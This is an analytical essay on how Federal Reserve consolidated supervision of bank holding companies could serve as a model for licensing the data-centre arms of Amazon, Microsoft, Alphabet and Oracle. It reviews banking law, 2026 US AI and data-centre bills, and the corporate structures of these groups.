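# Bank Holding Company Supervision as a Model for Licensing Hyperscalers' Data-Centre Arms

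## Bank holding companies, cloud companies and the licensing question

A bank holding company controls one or more banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, supervises the holding company even where another agency supervises the bank itself. Congress created this arrangement with the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, partly because bank owners could use other companies to do things the law forbade banks to do. A government that wants some control over the largest AI data centres faces a similar problem. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google) and Oracle run many of them, and these groups also sell groceries, office software, advertising and databases. If the government licensed the data centres, it would have to decide whether its authority covered only the part of the group that runs them or also the parent company.

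### Charters, parents and affiliates

A bank charter is a government's permission for a company to operate as a bank. Either the federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or a state banking department grants it, and it applies to one legal company. That company can take deposits insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, a standing facility for lending to banks. Regulators watch banks closely because of this public backing and because a large bank's failure can damage the rest of the financial system.

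Suppose one company owns a bank, a stockbroker and an insurer. The owner is the parent, and the three companies are its subsidiaries and one another's affiliates. Each is a separate legal person with its own assets, contracts and debts, so if the insurer fails, its creditors cannot ordinarily seize the bank's loans. The bank's charter covers only the bank, so it does not give the insurer the right to take insured deposits. According to *Bank Holding Companies* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, the rules on the rest of the group exist to keep the bank's public backing from reaching the affiliates and to stop the affiliates from weakening the bank.

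Businesses set up separate companies for many reasons. Some countries insist on a local subsidiary, some activities need one, and a separate company can lower a tax bill, escape a burdensome regulator or settle in advance which creditors get paid in a bankruptcy. The 50 largest American bank holding companies had a median of 39 subsidiaries in 2017, and one had 1,258. Most of these subsidiaries are not banks, but non-bank subsidiaries held only about a fifth of holding companies' assets in 2022. The typical banking group is therefore a bank with smaller businesses around it, and the law helps keep it that way by barring bank holding companies, with some exceptions, from non-financial commerce. Amazon, for example, could not ordinarily become a bank holding company and keep its retail business. A hyperscaler's parent is a commercial parent, meaning that its main business lies outside the activity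 the government would license, so the banking model would have to be adapted to fit it.

The history of bank holding companies shows that when a licence covers only one company in a group, the owners can escape its rules by moving the activity to an affiliate. Until 1927 a national bank could have only one branch, and for decades afterwards banks could not open branches across state lines. Owners got round these limits by forming holding companies that owned several banks, and some of these companies also owned commercial businesses. Congress closed part of the gap with the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which it has amended repeatedly since. By the end of 2023 holding companies controlled 87% of American banks and 95% of commercial banking assets. Owners can sometimes escape rules that cover only the parent by getting rid of the parent. Some large banks have no holding company, which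 exempts them from the stricter rules for large holding companies, and two of the three large banks that failed in 2023 had none.

### Hyperscalers and the compute licence

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres and rents out computing capacity worldwide over the internet, charging customers for what they use. Amazon does this through Amazon Web Services, Microsoft through Azure, Alphabet through Google Cloud, and Oracle through its own cloud business. Their customers include banks, governments, shops and AI developers. A 2023 post on the technology blog Interconnected predicted that almost everyone who builds or uses AI applications would get computing power from one or two of these platforms, apart from a few rich or cautious firms that buy their own chips. Some of the largest AI developers have since begun to build their own data centres, so the prediction fits smaller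 developers better than the largest ones.

The other users are inside the group. Alphabet trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft develop models too, while Oracle mainly hosts other companies' work. Whatever part of a group owns or runs the data centres and decides who gets their capacity is its data-centre arm, whether or not it is a company in its own right. (Often it is not one neat company, and the government might have to require the group to create one.)

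A compute licence is a hypothetical government permission to operate data centres above a set size. Its conditions might require the licensee, the legal entity that holds the licence and answers for it, to check who its customers are, report very large AI projects and guard the models it stores.

Interconnected argued for regulating AI through the cloud companies because the United States has only a handful that matter for AI, compared with more than 4,000 banks, and they already meet demanding audit rules to serve their bank customers. It also conceded that a threshold based on computing power goes out of date as training gets cheaper, and that new duties tend to entrench the big companies that can afford them. The second concern has some force, since Microsoft and OpenAI had themselves promoted customer checks by cloud companies.

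### Four harms

How far up the group the government's authority needs to reach depends on the harm it wants to prevent.

If the licensee had to report any training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a certain size, an outside customer could try to avoid a report by splitting the run across several accounts or renting through shell companies. The data-centre arm would still have most of the evidence, because its staff know who holds each account, how many chips it uses and how the machines connect to one another. They can also cut the customer off. A regulator with authority over the arm alone could therefore detect and stop much of this evasion. The main gap is that a sales affiliate may hold the contract and the customer's identity documents.

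When the group trains the model itself, the request for ten thousand chips comes from an affiliate or a division of the parent, perhaps with no contract or invoice. The people who approve it may answer to the same chief executive as the people who should report it. Data-centre staff can tell that the chips are busy, but the developers know what the training run is for and whether twenty jobs are really parts of a single run. An inspector with no right to question the developers would have to rely on the data-centre arm for information about its parent. A rough equivalent in banking is a bank lending to a sister company on favourable terms, and American law restricts dealings between banks and their affiliates for that reason.

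Theft raises a different difficulty. A trained model consists largely of its weights, which are files of numbers, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Even if the data centre has excellent physical security, an intruder can steal the files through systems that the whole group shares, such as the employee login service or the tool that sends software updates to every machine. If the parent runs the login service, the arm's managers may have no power to fix it, however strict their licence.

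A parent can also do harm by underfunding the arm. The arm needs money every year for security and for staying ready to shut down safely, which requires staff to stop the running models, secure or delete the weights and return customers' data. A parent that is short of cash or has lost interest can cut the arm's budget, but the arm must still meet its licence conditions, and a fine on the arm only deepens the shortage. Banking law has its most direct precedent for this case. A bank holding company must act as a "source of strength" by giving its bank financial help when the bank is in distress.

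### Three designs

Under a subsidiary-only design, the regulator licenses the data-centre arm and has no authority over the parent. The arm files the reports, admits the inspectors and pays the fines. This design intrudes least on businesses unrelated to AI, and it works best when the arm's customer is outside the corporate group.

Under a subsidiary-plus-parent-duties design, the data-centre arm holds the licence and is ring-fenced from its affiliates by legal, financial and operational limits on what passes between them. The parent accepts specific duties of support and disclosure, such as funding the arm's security and declaring the group's own training runs. The regulator can enforce only those duties against the parent, so the design's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the drafters anticipated the right ones.

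Under a whole-group design, the regulator would supervise the parent and all its businesses, as the Federal Reserve does with a banking group. Inspectors could follow a training run from the data centre to the research team that ordered it, or trace a security fault to the corporate login service. The drawback is that the regulator would also have authority over online shops and advertising, which it has little reason to understand.

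### US law in December 2026

No federal law in force requires a compute licence. The nearest thing is an export rule on remote access to advanced chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) gave its purpose as preventing companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip speed. An Nvidia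 H100, a chip from 2022, rates at roughly 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The capacity of data centres that share work over a network is added together.

A foreign data centre also needs authorisation if, after the sale, it starts using its existing chips to serve such a customer, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

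The ownership test is the useful part for a licence designer, because the rule applies it to data centres' owners as well as their customers. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, but qualifying recipients with a US-headquartered ultimate parent are exempt, subject to reporting. A hyperscaler's Malaysian subsidiary can therefore be treated differently from a local competitor because of its ultimate parent. But the rule puts no general duty on that parent, and a company that rents chips in Virginia to an American developer needs no licence under it. The rule also abolished the Data Center Validated End-User programme, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under that programme the department could approve foreign data centres in advance to receive chips, so it resembled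 a facility licence more closely than the remaining rules do.

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The Act mainly speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, but it also makes data centres pay for the new generation and transmission they require, as CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill* reported. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* described the Senate's version, in which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission writes the cost protections, which apply to data centres that need more than 20 megawatts. These provisions cover who pays for power and give no agency authority over who uses the chips or for what.

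Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed two bills in July 2026 that come closer to the subject. The law firm King & Spalding analysed both in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The data-centre bill, S.5054, would cover facilities with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, roughly the average draw of 20,000 American homes. Their operators would report water and electricity use, backup power and similar matters to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and new sites would file estimates 180 days before opening. Fines could reach $100,000 a day for knowing failures. Operators would not have to disclose their customers or training runs, so the bill would expose none of the four harms. King & Spalding also advised companies to work out who controls the relevant data and to assign the reporting duty by contract, which suggests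 that even a simple disclosure law raises the question of which company is responsible.

The other bill, S.5061, would require developers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access to them at least 21 days before release. It defines frontier models by their performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security or safety. An executive order of June 2026 had already invited developers to submit models for testing voluntarily. Under S.5061 the agency could offer guidance but not block a release, and King & Spalding called the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The duty applies only to models released into commerce, so a group could train a dangerous model and use it internally without giving the agency access.

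Neither bill had become law by early December, and others have been introduced. Eugene Vindman, a Democratic representative from Virginia, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October. It would make operators disclose ownership as well as energy and water use, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). The ownership disclosures would at least give a future licensing agency an initial list of parent companies. H.R. 9183, a bill from June, would require annual environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*).

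Two further bills would let the government stop work on a model. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one in September, which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would administer, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and could lose it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This is a true licence, though for the model rather than the data centre. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.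 Because it covers internal use, this power would extend to a model that a hyperscaler trained and never sold.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It also cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. In early December, members were still trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

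## How the Federal Reserve supervises a whole banking group

Large banking groups often run their businesses with little regard to which legal company does the work. One treasury desk may raise money for several subsidiaries, and one risk department may set limits for all of them. A supervisor with authority over only one subsidiary can therefore miss a danger that starts in the parent or another subsidiary. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) made this case for consolidated supervision, which covers the parent and all its businesses together, in *Consolidated Supervision of Bank Holding Companies* (2008), a letter to examiners known as SR 08-9. In 2012 the Fed replaced the letter with SR 12-17 for the largest groups.

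### From the 1956 Act to Dodd-Frank

The Fed first asked Congress for a law on bank holding companies in 1927. Congress began in 1933 with limits on dealings between banks and their affiliates, and in 1956 it passed the Bank Holding Company Act. Its immediate concern was Transamerica, a holding company whose rapid growth in the western states threatened the legal limits on banks' size and reach. The Act put bank holding companies under the Fed's supervision and restricted the other businesses they could own.

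The original Act covered only companies with two or more banks, so the owner of a single bank could still run a commercial business alongside it. In 1970 Congress extended the Act to companies with one bank and allowed holding companies to own businesses closely related to banking. For years the Act also defined a bank as an institution that both took deposits and made commercial loans, so an owner could avoid the Act by giving up either activity. In 1987 Congress extended the definition to any bank with insured deposits. The drafters of a compute licence would repeat the mistake in the earlier definition if they covered only data centres that both train models and run them for customers.

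In a history of the Bank Holding Company Act cited by the Congressional Research Service, Saule Omarova and Margaret Tahyar argue that Congress wrote the original Act and each major amendment to bring in or leave out one specific company. A licence that applied to four hyperscalers would probably attract similar lobbying over which companies it covers.

The Fed's role as supervisor of the whole group developed after several holding companies failed in the 1970s, and Congress gave the Fed formal authority in 1983. By the late 1990s regulators had let banking groups into much of the securities business. In 1998 the Fed conditionally approved Citicorp's merger with Travelers, whose securities and insurance businesses went well beyond what the Act allowed. The merged company, Citigroup, would have had to sell or change those businesses if the law had stayed the same.

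The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let banks, securities firms and insurers operate under one parent, but left supervision of the securities firms to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and of the insurers to state insurance departments. Banking lawyers call these agencies functional regulators. The Act required the Fed to rely on their reports and examinations as far as possible, and barred it from setting capital requirements for the companies they regulate.

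The 2008 financial crisis showed how much risk had built up outside this system. The five large securities firms that dominated Wall Street were not bank holding companies. During the crisis, one went bankrupt, bank holding companies bought two, and the other two became bank holding companies themselves. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress widened the Fed's authority over non-bank subsidiaries and moved supervision of savings associations' holding companies to the Fed from another agency. It also required stricter rules for bank holding companies with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised that threshold to $100 billion and let the Fed decide how many of the rules to apply to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

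### Approval and permitted business

A company must get the Fed's approval before it takes control of a bank, which can mean owning well under half of its shares. The Fed considers the effect on competition and financial stability, the company's finances and managers, its record of combating money laundering and how well it will serve local communities. It also consults the bank's own regulator. A merger cannot ordinarily leave one group with more than 10% of the country's deposits or 30% of a state's.

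The Fed must also consider whether the company will give supervisors the information they need in future. This part of the approval process would be the easiest for a compute licence to copy. A hyperscaler that would not let inspectors trace chips from its data centres to its research teams would fail the test before it opened a site, when refusing a licence would not harm its customers.

Once approved, a bank holding company can do only what the law permits. It may own up to 5% of a non-financial company without controlling it, and it may own businesses closely related to banking. The Fed's list of such businesses has grown over the decades and includes credit bureaus, equipment leasing, tax preparation and couriers for financial documents. The company needs the Fed's permission for anything it has not already approved.

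A group that wants to underwrite securities or insurance can elect to become a financial holding company, as 502 of the 3,407 top-level bank holding companies had done by the end of 2023. The parent and its banks must be "well capitalized" and "well managed", and the banks must have at least a satisfactory record of lending in their communities. A financial holding company can buy an entire commercial business as an investment, but only for a limited time, and it cannot run the business day to day. The Fed has also let some groups trade physical commodities, and has approved disease management and a mail-order pharmacy as "complementary" to finance.

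A regulator of hyperscalers could copy the link between good management and permission to expand, though not the ban on commerce. For example, a licence could let a well-run data-centre arm add capacity by notifying the regulator, but require a badly run one to get approval first.

### Reports and consolidated capital

The Fed can require the parent and its subsidiaries to report on their finances, their systems for controlling risk and their compliance with the law. Its regular forms, the FR Y series, cover the whole group, the parent alone and the non-bank subsidiaries. Complex groups file more of these forms. The Fed must use audited accounts and reports made to other regulators where these already contain the information it needs.

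The separate figures matter because group accounts cancel out whatever one company in the group owes another. If a parent lends $2 billion to its securities dealer, the loan disappears from the group's balance sheet, although an examiner could learn a great deal from it about how the dealer pays its bills. Similarly, a hyperscaler's total chip count would not show a compute regulator how many chips the cloud business had handed to the group's own AI laboratory.

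Capital is the part of a company's funding that it does not have to repay, mainly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before creditors lose money. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of capital. Its parent owns all the shares, but raised only $6 billion from its own shareholders and borrowed the other $4 billion. An examiner looking only at the bank finds capital of 10% of assets. The group as a whole has capital of only 6%, because the parent must repay the $4 billion it borrowed. If the bank loses $7 billion, it still has capital left, but the parent owes more than it owns and cannot help.

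For this reason the Fed has set capital requirements for holding companies since 1981. The Collins Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, made the group's requirements at least as strict as its banks'. Most groups with less than $3 billion in assets are exempt. The group must have enough capital in total, but no non-bank subsidiary has to meet the requirement by itself, and the Fed still cannot set a capital requirement for a regulated securities dealer or insurer.

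The Fed also stress-tests large groups by estimating their losses in an imagined severe recession, and it uses the results to set part of their capital requirements. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to average the results over two years and to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026).

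The federal bank regulators proposed new capital rules in March 2026 that, combined with other recent and pending changes, would cut the core capital requirement for the largest holding companies by about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* put the cuts at up to 5.2% for regional groups and 7.8% for community banks.

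### Who examines which company

A bank keeps the same supervisors when it belongs to a group. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines a national bank, while a state-chartered bank is supervised by its state and by either the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the SEC and state insurance departments examine the group's securities and insurance subsidiaries. The Fed examines the parent and any non-bank subsidiary that has no regulator of its own, and it combines all the regulators' findings to assess the group.

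Under SR 08-9, Fed staff supervise a banking group in three ways. They monitor the group continuously by meeting its managers and reading internal reports and audits. When they do not understand a business well enough, they carry out a "discovery review" to learn how it works. They also test whether particular controls work, for example by checking a sample of transactions against the group's records.

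The Fed tests some areas at least every three years and reviews them every year for changes. These include the group's internal audit department and how the parent and its non-bank businesses fund themselves. In groups with a large role in critical financial markets, the tests cover whether data centres are far enough apart and whether the group can recover from an outage. Bank examiners therefore already have some experience of judging data centres, though for reliability rather than for what customers compute in them.

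The Fed examines non-bank businesses more narrowly than its authority allows. SR 08-9 directs examiners to focus mainly on whether such a business could seriously harm the bank, financially or legally, or weaken the parent's ability to support the bank. Some bank rules also don't apply to non-bank companies, because they lack the banks' public backing. A whole-group compute licence could similarly give the regulator the power to examine any part of Amazon, but the regulator would look into the retail business only to follow up something that affected the data centres.

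Until recently, examiners also looked for reputational risk, the danger that bad publicity about one business would damage the others. The Fed announced in June 2025 that it would drop the concept from examinations, and removed it from SR 12-17 on 1 October 2025 and from SR 08-9 on 9 January 2026. It reasoned that its other risk categories already cover any real threat to a bank's soundness. Examiners therefore have one fewer reason to question a non-bank business that is legal and profitable but embarrassing. If a compute licence allowed inspection whenever an affiliate "created risk" for the data-centre arm, a later regulator could reduce its coverage in the same way by redefining risk. The licence's drafters would do better to name the facts that permit an inspection.

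The Fed has more trouble examining a securities dealer or an insurer. Under the procedure in SR 08-9, its staff first read the existing reports. They may then examine the subsidiary if they reasonably decide they need to, for example to understand how it controls risks that could threaten the bank. If they want a special report, they must first ask the subsidiary's own regulator to get it. In 2010, Dodd-Frank loosened the underlying law's limits on the Fed and required it to examine non-bank subsidiaries that do the same business as a bank, such as lending, to the same standard as a bank. But in 2024 the Congressional Research Service still described the Fed's authority over separately regulated subsidiaries as slight.

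The Federal Reserve's *Consolidated Supervision Framework for Large Financial Institutions* (2012), or SR 12-17, now governs supervision of the largest groups. Its stated threshold is $50 billion in assets, but the Fed's large-bank programme currently starts at $100 billion. SR 08-9 still applies below that size, mainly to regional groups, because small groups follow simpler procedures. The Fed does not examine a simple holding company that has less than $3 billion in assets and a bank with a satisfactory rating.

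Supervision aims to protect the bank, and SR 12-17 adds the aim of limiting the damage to the economy if the group fails. Each group must keep a recovery plan for saving itself and a resolution plan, or "living will", for closing down in an orderly way without special government support. The resolution plan must explain how the group would fund critical operations during the collapse and protect the bank from trouble in its affiliates. Examiners also run "horizontal" reviews, asking several large groups the same questions at once. With only four hyperscalers to compare, a compute regulator could run such reviews with little effort and would quickly learn which companies' explanations were unusual.

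### Ratings and the 2025 change

The Fed turns its findings into confidential ratings. For a group with less than $100 billion in assets, it grades risk management, financial condition and the likely impact of the parent and non-bank subsidiaries on the bank. Banks' own supervisors rate them separately under a system called CAMELS. CAMELS grades capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from one to five, as Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Floats Bank Rating, Regulatory Threshold Changes* (2026) explained.

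The Federal Reserve gives groups with $100 billion or more in assets separate grades for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. The best grade is Broadly Meets Expectations, followed by Conditionally Meets Expectations, Deficient-1 and Deficient-2. Deficient-1 means that a weakness puts the firm's ability to stay sound at significant risk. Deficient-2 means that a weakness already threatens the firm or has made it unsafe.

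The Fed relaxed its test for "well managed" status in a notice of 17 November 2025, with effect from 16 January 2026. Previously, a group with a Deficient-1 or Deficient-2 grade in any component lost that status, and with it the freedom to make certain acquisitions and start certain activities without first asking the Fed. A group can now have a Deficient-1 in one component and still count as well managed if its other two grades are at least Conditionally Meets Expectations. It still loses the status if it has two Deficient-1 grades or one Deficient-2. The Fed also no longer presumes that a Deficient-1 will lead to enforcement action, though it still presumes that a Deficient-2 will lead to formal action.

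The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, had supported the change, arguing that the old test gave implausible results. In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, Bowman (2025) noted that nearly two-thirds of large financial holding companies were not considered well managed despite their substantial capital and liquidity. The Federal Reserve (2025) added that firms without well-managed status had core capital ratios about three percentage points higher than firms with it. Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, voted against the proposal, according to Banking Dive.

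Critics objected that the holding company of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, would have passed the new test. The Fed replied that the failure had wider causes than the group's "well managed" status. Others argued that Congress had required good management and adequate capital separately, so plentiful capital could not prove that a firm was well run. They also argued that the governance grade was in effect a management rating, and so had to be satisfactory under the 1956 Act. The Fed answered that all three components assess management, so no single one is the management rating.

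The Fed's position is at least arguable for banks, because capital can cover the losses that weak controls cause. Copying it for data-centre arms would be a mistake, because a strong balance sheet cannot recover stolen model weights. A regulator that graded these arms should therefore make security a separate pass-or-fail test, so that good grades elsewhere could not offset a failure.

In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 large firms lacked well-managed status, and the Fed estimated that the new test would give it to between three and seven of them. The range is wide because a firm also loses the status if one of its banks has a poor rating, which the change does not affect. By June 2026, roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets were well managed, according to *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026). If the two counts cover roughly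 the same firms, the new test explains a rise from 53% to 72% at most. The rest must have come from better grades, either because the firms had improved or because examiners had become more lenient.

Losing well-managed status does seem to affect firms. Their assets grew by about 3.5% in the year before a downgrade and 1.1% in the year after, compared with 6.7% a year for firms that were well managed throughout. But the Federal Reserve conceded that the problems behind the downgrade, and the work of fixing them, may have slowed growth by themselves.

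Bank-level ratings may be moving in the same direction. The Fed published operating principles for its supervisors in November 2025 and updated them in May 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Supervision and Regulation Report*, 2026). Bowman has said they require examiners to concentrate on material financial risk. Federal regulators then proposed changes to CAMELS that could make it harder to penalise a bank for governance or compliance faults unless those faults pose a clear financial threat (Hill, *Bank Ratings Would Focus More On Financial Risk Under Plan*, 2026). By August banks were asking for further changes, possibly including an end to separate management ratings (Hill, *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*, 2026).

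### Orders against the parent and its subsidiaries

Most problems do not lead to a formal order. Examiners send the group a written list of "Matters Requiring Attention", check whether it has dealt with them and lower its ratings if it has not. If that fails, the Fed can issue a cease-and-desist order or fine the company.

The Fed can use these powers against the parent or a non-bank subsidiary for an unsafe practice or a breach of the law in the company's own business, even if the bank has no direct part in it. It can also make the parent close or sell a business that seriously endangers the bank. But it may act against a securities dealer or insurer only to deal with an unsafe practice or breach of duty that poses a material risk to an affiliated bank or to the payments system.

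The Fed can bind a parent company directly, as it did with Silvergate. In March 2023 the parent of Silvergate Bank announced that it would voluntarily close the bank and repay the depositors. In June, with the consent of both companies, the Fed issued an order that required them to put depositors first and preserve cash, and stopped payouts to shareholders and departing executives. The OCC or a state regulator can restrict what a bank does with its own money, but the Fed oversees the parent's cash.

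The harshest sanctions are weaker in practice. A group that stops being well managed can in theory lose its status as a financial holding company and have to give up securities underwriting. One commenter on the 2025 change pointed out that the Fed had never revoked the status. The Fed did not dispute this, but replied that losing the "well managed" label restricts a firm in other ways.

### A group with a bank, a securities dealer and an insurer

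Suppose a group has $150 billion of assets, which puts it under SR 12-17. Its parent owns a national bank with $110 billion, a securities dealer with $22 billion, a life insurer with $15 billion and a small equipment-leasing company with $3 billion. (The combination is legal but now unusual, since no financial holding company with more than $10 billion in assets has a significant insurance business.)

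| Company | Main examiner | What the Fed does |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Fed | Examines its governance, debts, cash and group-wide risk controls |
| National bank | OCC | Reads the OCC's reports and checks whether the rest of the group endangers the bank |
| Securities dealer | SEC and the industry's self-regulatory body | Relies on their reports, and examines the dealer itself only when these are not enough |
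| Life insurer | State insurance department | Relies on the department's reports, with the same fallback |
| Leasing company | Fed | Examines it directly if its risks justify the effort |

The bank has lent $900 million to a property developer. The dealer holds $500 million of the developer's bonds, the insurer owns $700 million of mortgages on its buildings, and the leasing company has $100 million of equipment on its sites. Each amount is reasonable for the company that holds it, so the OCC, the SEC and the insurance department each have little reason to object. Together the amounts come to $2.2 billion, about a sixth of the group's $13 billion of capital. The Fed can ask the parent's risk department for the total. If the department cannot produce it, that failure would also count against the group's grade for governance and controls.

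The parent also has to repay $1 billion of bonds in March, and it plans to use dividends of $700 million from the bank and $300 million from the insurer. Then the developer defaults. If the resulting losses leave the bank undercapitalised, it cannot pay the dividend without approval. The insurer has also lost money, and the state department can block the parent from using the insurer's cash to rescue the bank if policyholders need protection. The OCC monitors the bank's capital and the department monitors the insurer's, but the Fed is the agency that regularly checks how the parent will pay its own debts. An examiner who had looked at the parent's cash forecast a year earlier could have told it to hold more cash or borrow for longer.

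The other agencies can see some of the group beyond the firms they supervise. They share information with the Fed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can examine a bank's affiliates to protect the insurance fund. The Fed's view is also imperfect, because it relies largely on other agencies' reports about the dealer and the insurer and may repeat their mistakes.

A compute regulator would start with less information than the Federal Reserve has. Alphabet might spread one large training run across data centres that belong to three subsidiaries, just as the banking group spread its lending to the developer across four. But no existing agency examines those subsidiaries for AI training, and the security audits that cloud customers ask for don't cover it. The regulator itself would have to gather the facts from each subsidiary before it could combine them.

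## Which companies own and run the data centres

A government can issue a compute licence only to a legal person, usually a company. "Azure" and "Google Cloud" are names for businesses, and several companies may share the work of each business. The regulator must first identify those companies and decide which one should hold the licence.

### Segments and subsidiaries

A reporting segment is a part of a group's business whose revenue and profit the group publishes separately. It cannot own buildings, employ engineers or hold a licence. American accounting rules base segments on how the chief executive reviews the business, so a group can change them without creating or closing any companies.

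Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the SEC, places Azure in a segment called Intelligent Cloud, along with Windows Server, the SQL Server database and consulting. Microsoft 365, LinkedIn and the Dynamics business software are in a different segment, although they are largely cloud services too. In the year to June 2026 Microsoft earned $214.4 billion from all its cloud services, while Intelligent Cloud brought in $137.8 billion, some of it from software that customers run on their own machines. Microsoft does not divide its assets among its segments. It generally allocates the cost of AI infrastructure by each segment's gross margin, so the cost charged to Intelligent Cloud is a poor guide to how many chips Azure uses.

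The list of subsidiaries attached to an annual report is more useful, because it names real companies. But SEC rules let a group leave out subsidiaries that would not be "significant" even if combined, roughly those that together make up less than a tenth of the group's assets or income. Microsoft lists eight subsidiaries. Three are Irish companies with Microsoft in their names, two belong to LinkedIn, two belong to the games publisher Activision, and the last is Microsoft Online, Inc. None is named after Azure or data centres.

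### What the filings show for each group

If Microsoft's unlisted subsidiaries are too small to matter even together, most of its data-centre property probably belongs to Microsoft Corporation itself, to one of the eight listed companies or to outside landlords. Microsoft also divides its long-lived assets, which include buildings, servers and goodwill, by the location of the company that controls them. In June 2026 American companies in the group held $300.4 billion of these assets and foreign ones held $175.2 billion, so a licence would need to name at least one American company and one foreign one.

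The rest of the filing is less precise. Microsoft owns 58 million square feet of property and leases another 54 million, but these figures combine data centres with offices and research sites. Of its 223,000 full-time employees, 89,000 work in operations, which includes product support, consulting and manufacturing as well as data centres. Microsoft does not say how many people each of its companies employs. It does state that its chief executive allocates resources to all three segments in the annual plan.

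Amazon comes closest to having a separate cloud company. Amazon (2026) treats Amazon Web Services, or AWS, as one of three segments that match how it manages its operations, but Amazon Web Services, Inc. is also a company in its own right, listed in Amazon's *List of Significant Subsidiaries* for 2017. Kove IO sued that company by name in December 2018, according to Amazon's *Commitments and Contingencies*. However, Lexchart's *Amazon Subsidiaries* (2025) identifies a different subsidiary, Amazon Data Services, Inc., as the one that manages data centres. In Europe, a Luxembourg company, Amazon Web Services EMEA, publishes its own accounts (*Befreiender Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2024 bis zum 31.12.2024*, 2025), and European financial regulators already oversee some cloud subsidiaries of this kind. A licence addressed to "AWS" could therefore mean any of at least three companies.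 The regulator would also have to ask Amazon which of them owns the chips, because the group accounts combine the parent with its subsidiaries, as Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* explain.

Alphabet Inc., the listed parent, is a holding company whose main operating company is Google LLC. Google Cloud is a segment of the group and brought in $58.7 billion of its $402.8 billion revenue in 2025. According to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, the group does not use asset information to evaluate its segments, so the segment figures don't show how many data centres serve Google Cloud and how many serve Search. Many probably serve both. In *Item 1. Business* of its annual report, Alphabet describes a single technical infrastructure that supplies AI chips to cloud customers and also supports its own products and model development, including Gemini.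 If Alphabet put only its cloud sales business into a new company and that company took the licence, the machines that train Gemini could remain outside the licence.

Oracle does not report its cloud business as a separate segment. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) divides the group into cloud and software, hardware, and services, so rented computing power shares a segment with database licences. Cloud services brought in 51% of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026, up from 37% two years earlier. Slightly more than half of that cloud revenue came from infrastructure, meaning rented computing and storage, and the rest from applications such as accounting software. Oracle also sells a version of its cloud, Exadata Cloud@Customer, that runs on Oracle's equipment in the customer's own building, so the operator and the site's owner are different companies even though Oracle does not lease the site.

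American filings leave these gaps because the SEC asks a listed group to describe its main properties and list its significant subsidiaries, but not to match the properties to the subsidiaries. County land records can fill some of the gaps because they name the company that holds each deed, but groups often buy land through project companies with unfamiliar names. State registers of secured loans sometimes list servers or chips that a borrower has pledged to a lender. Nobody keeps a public register of who owns AI chips.

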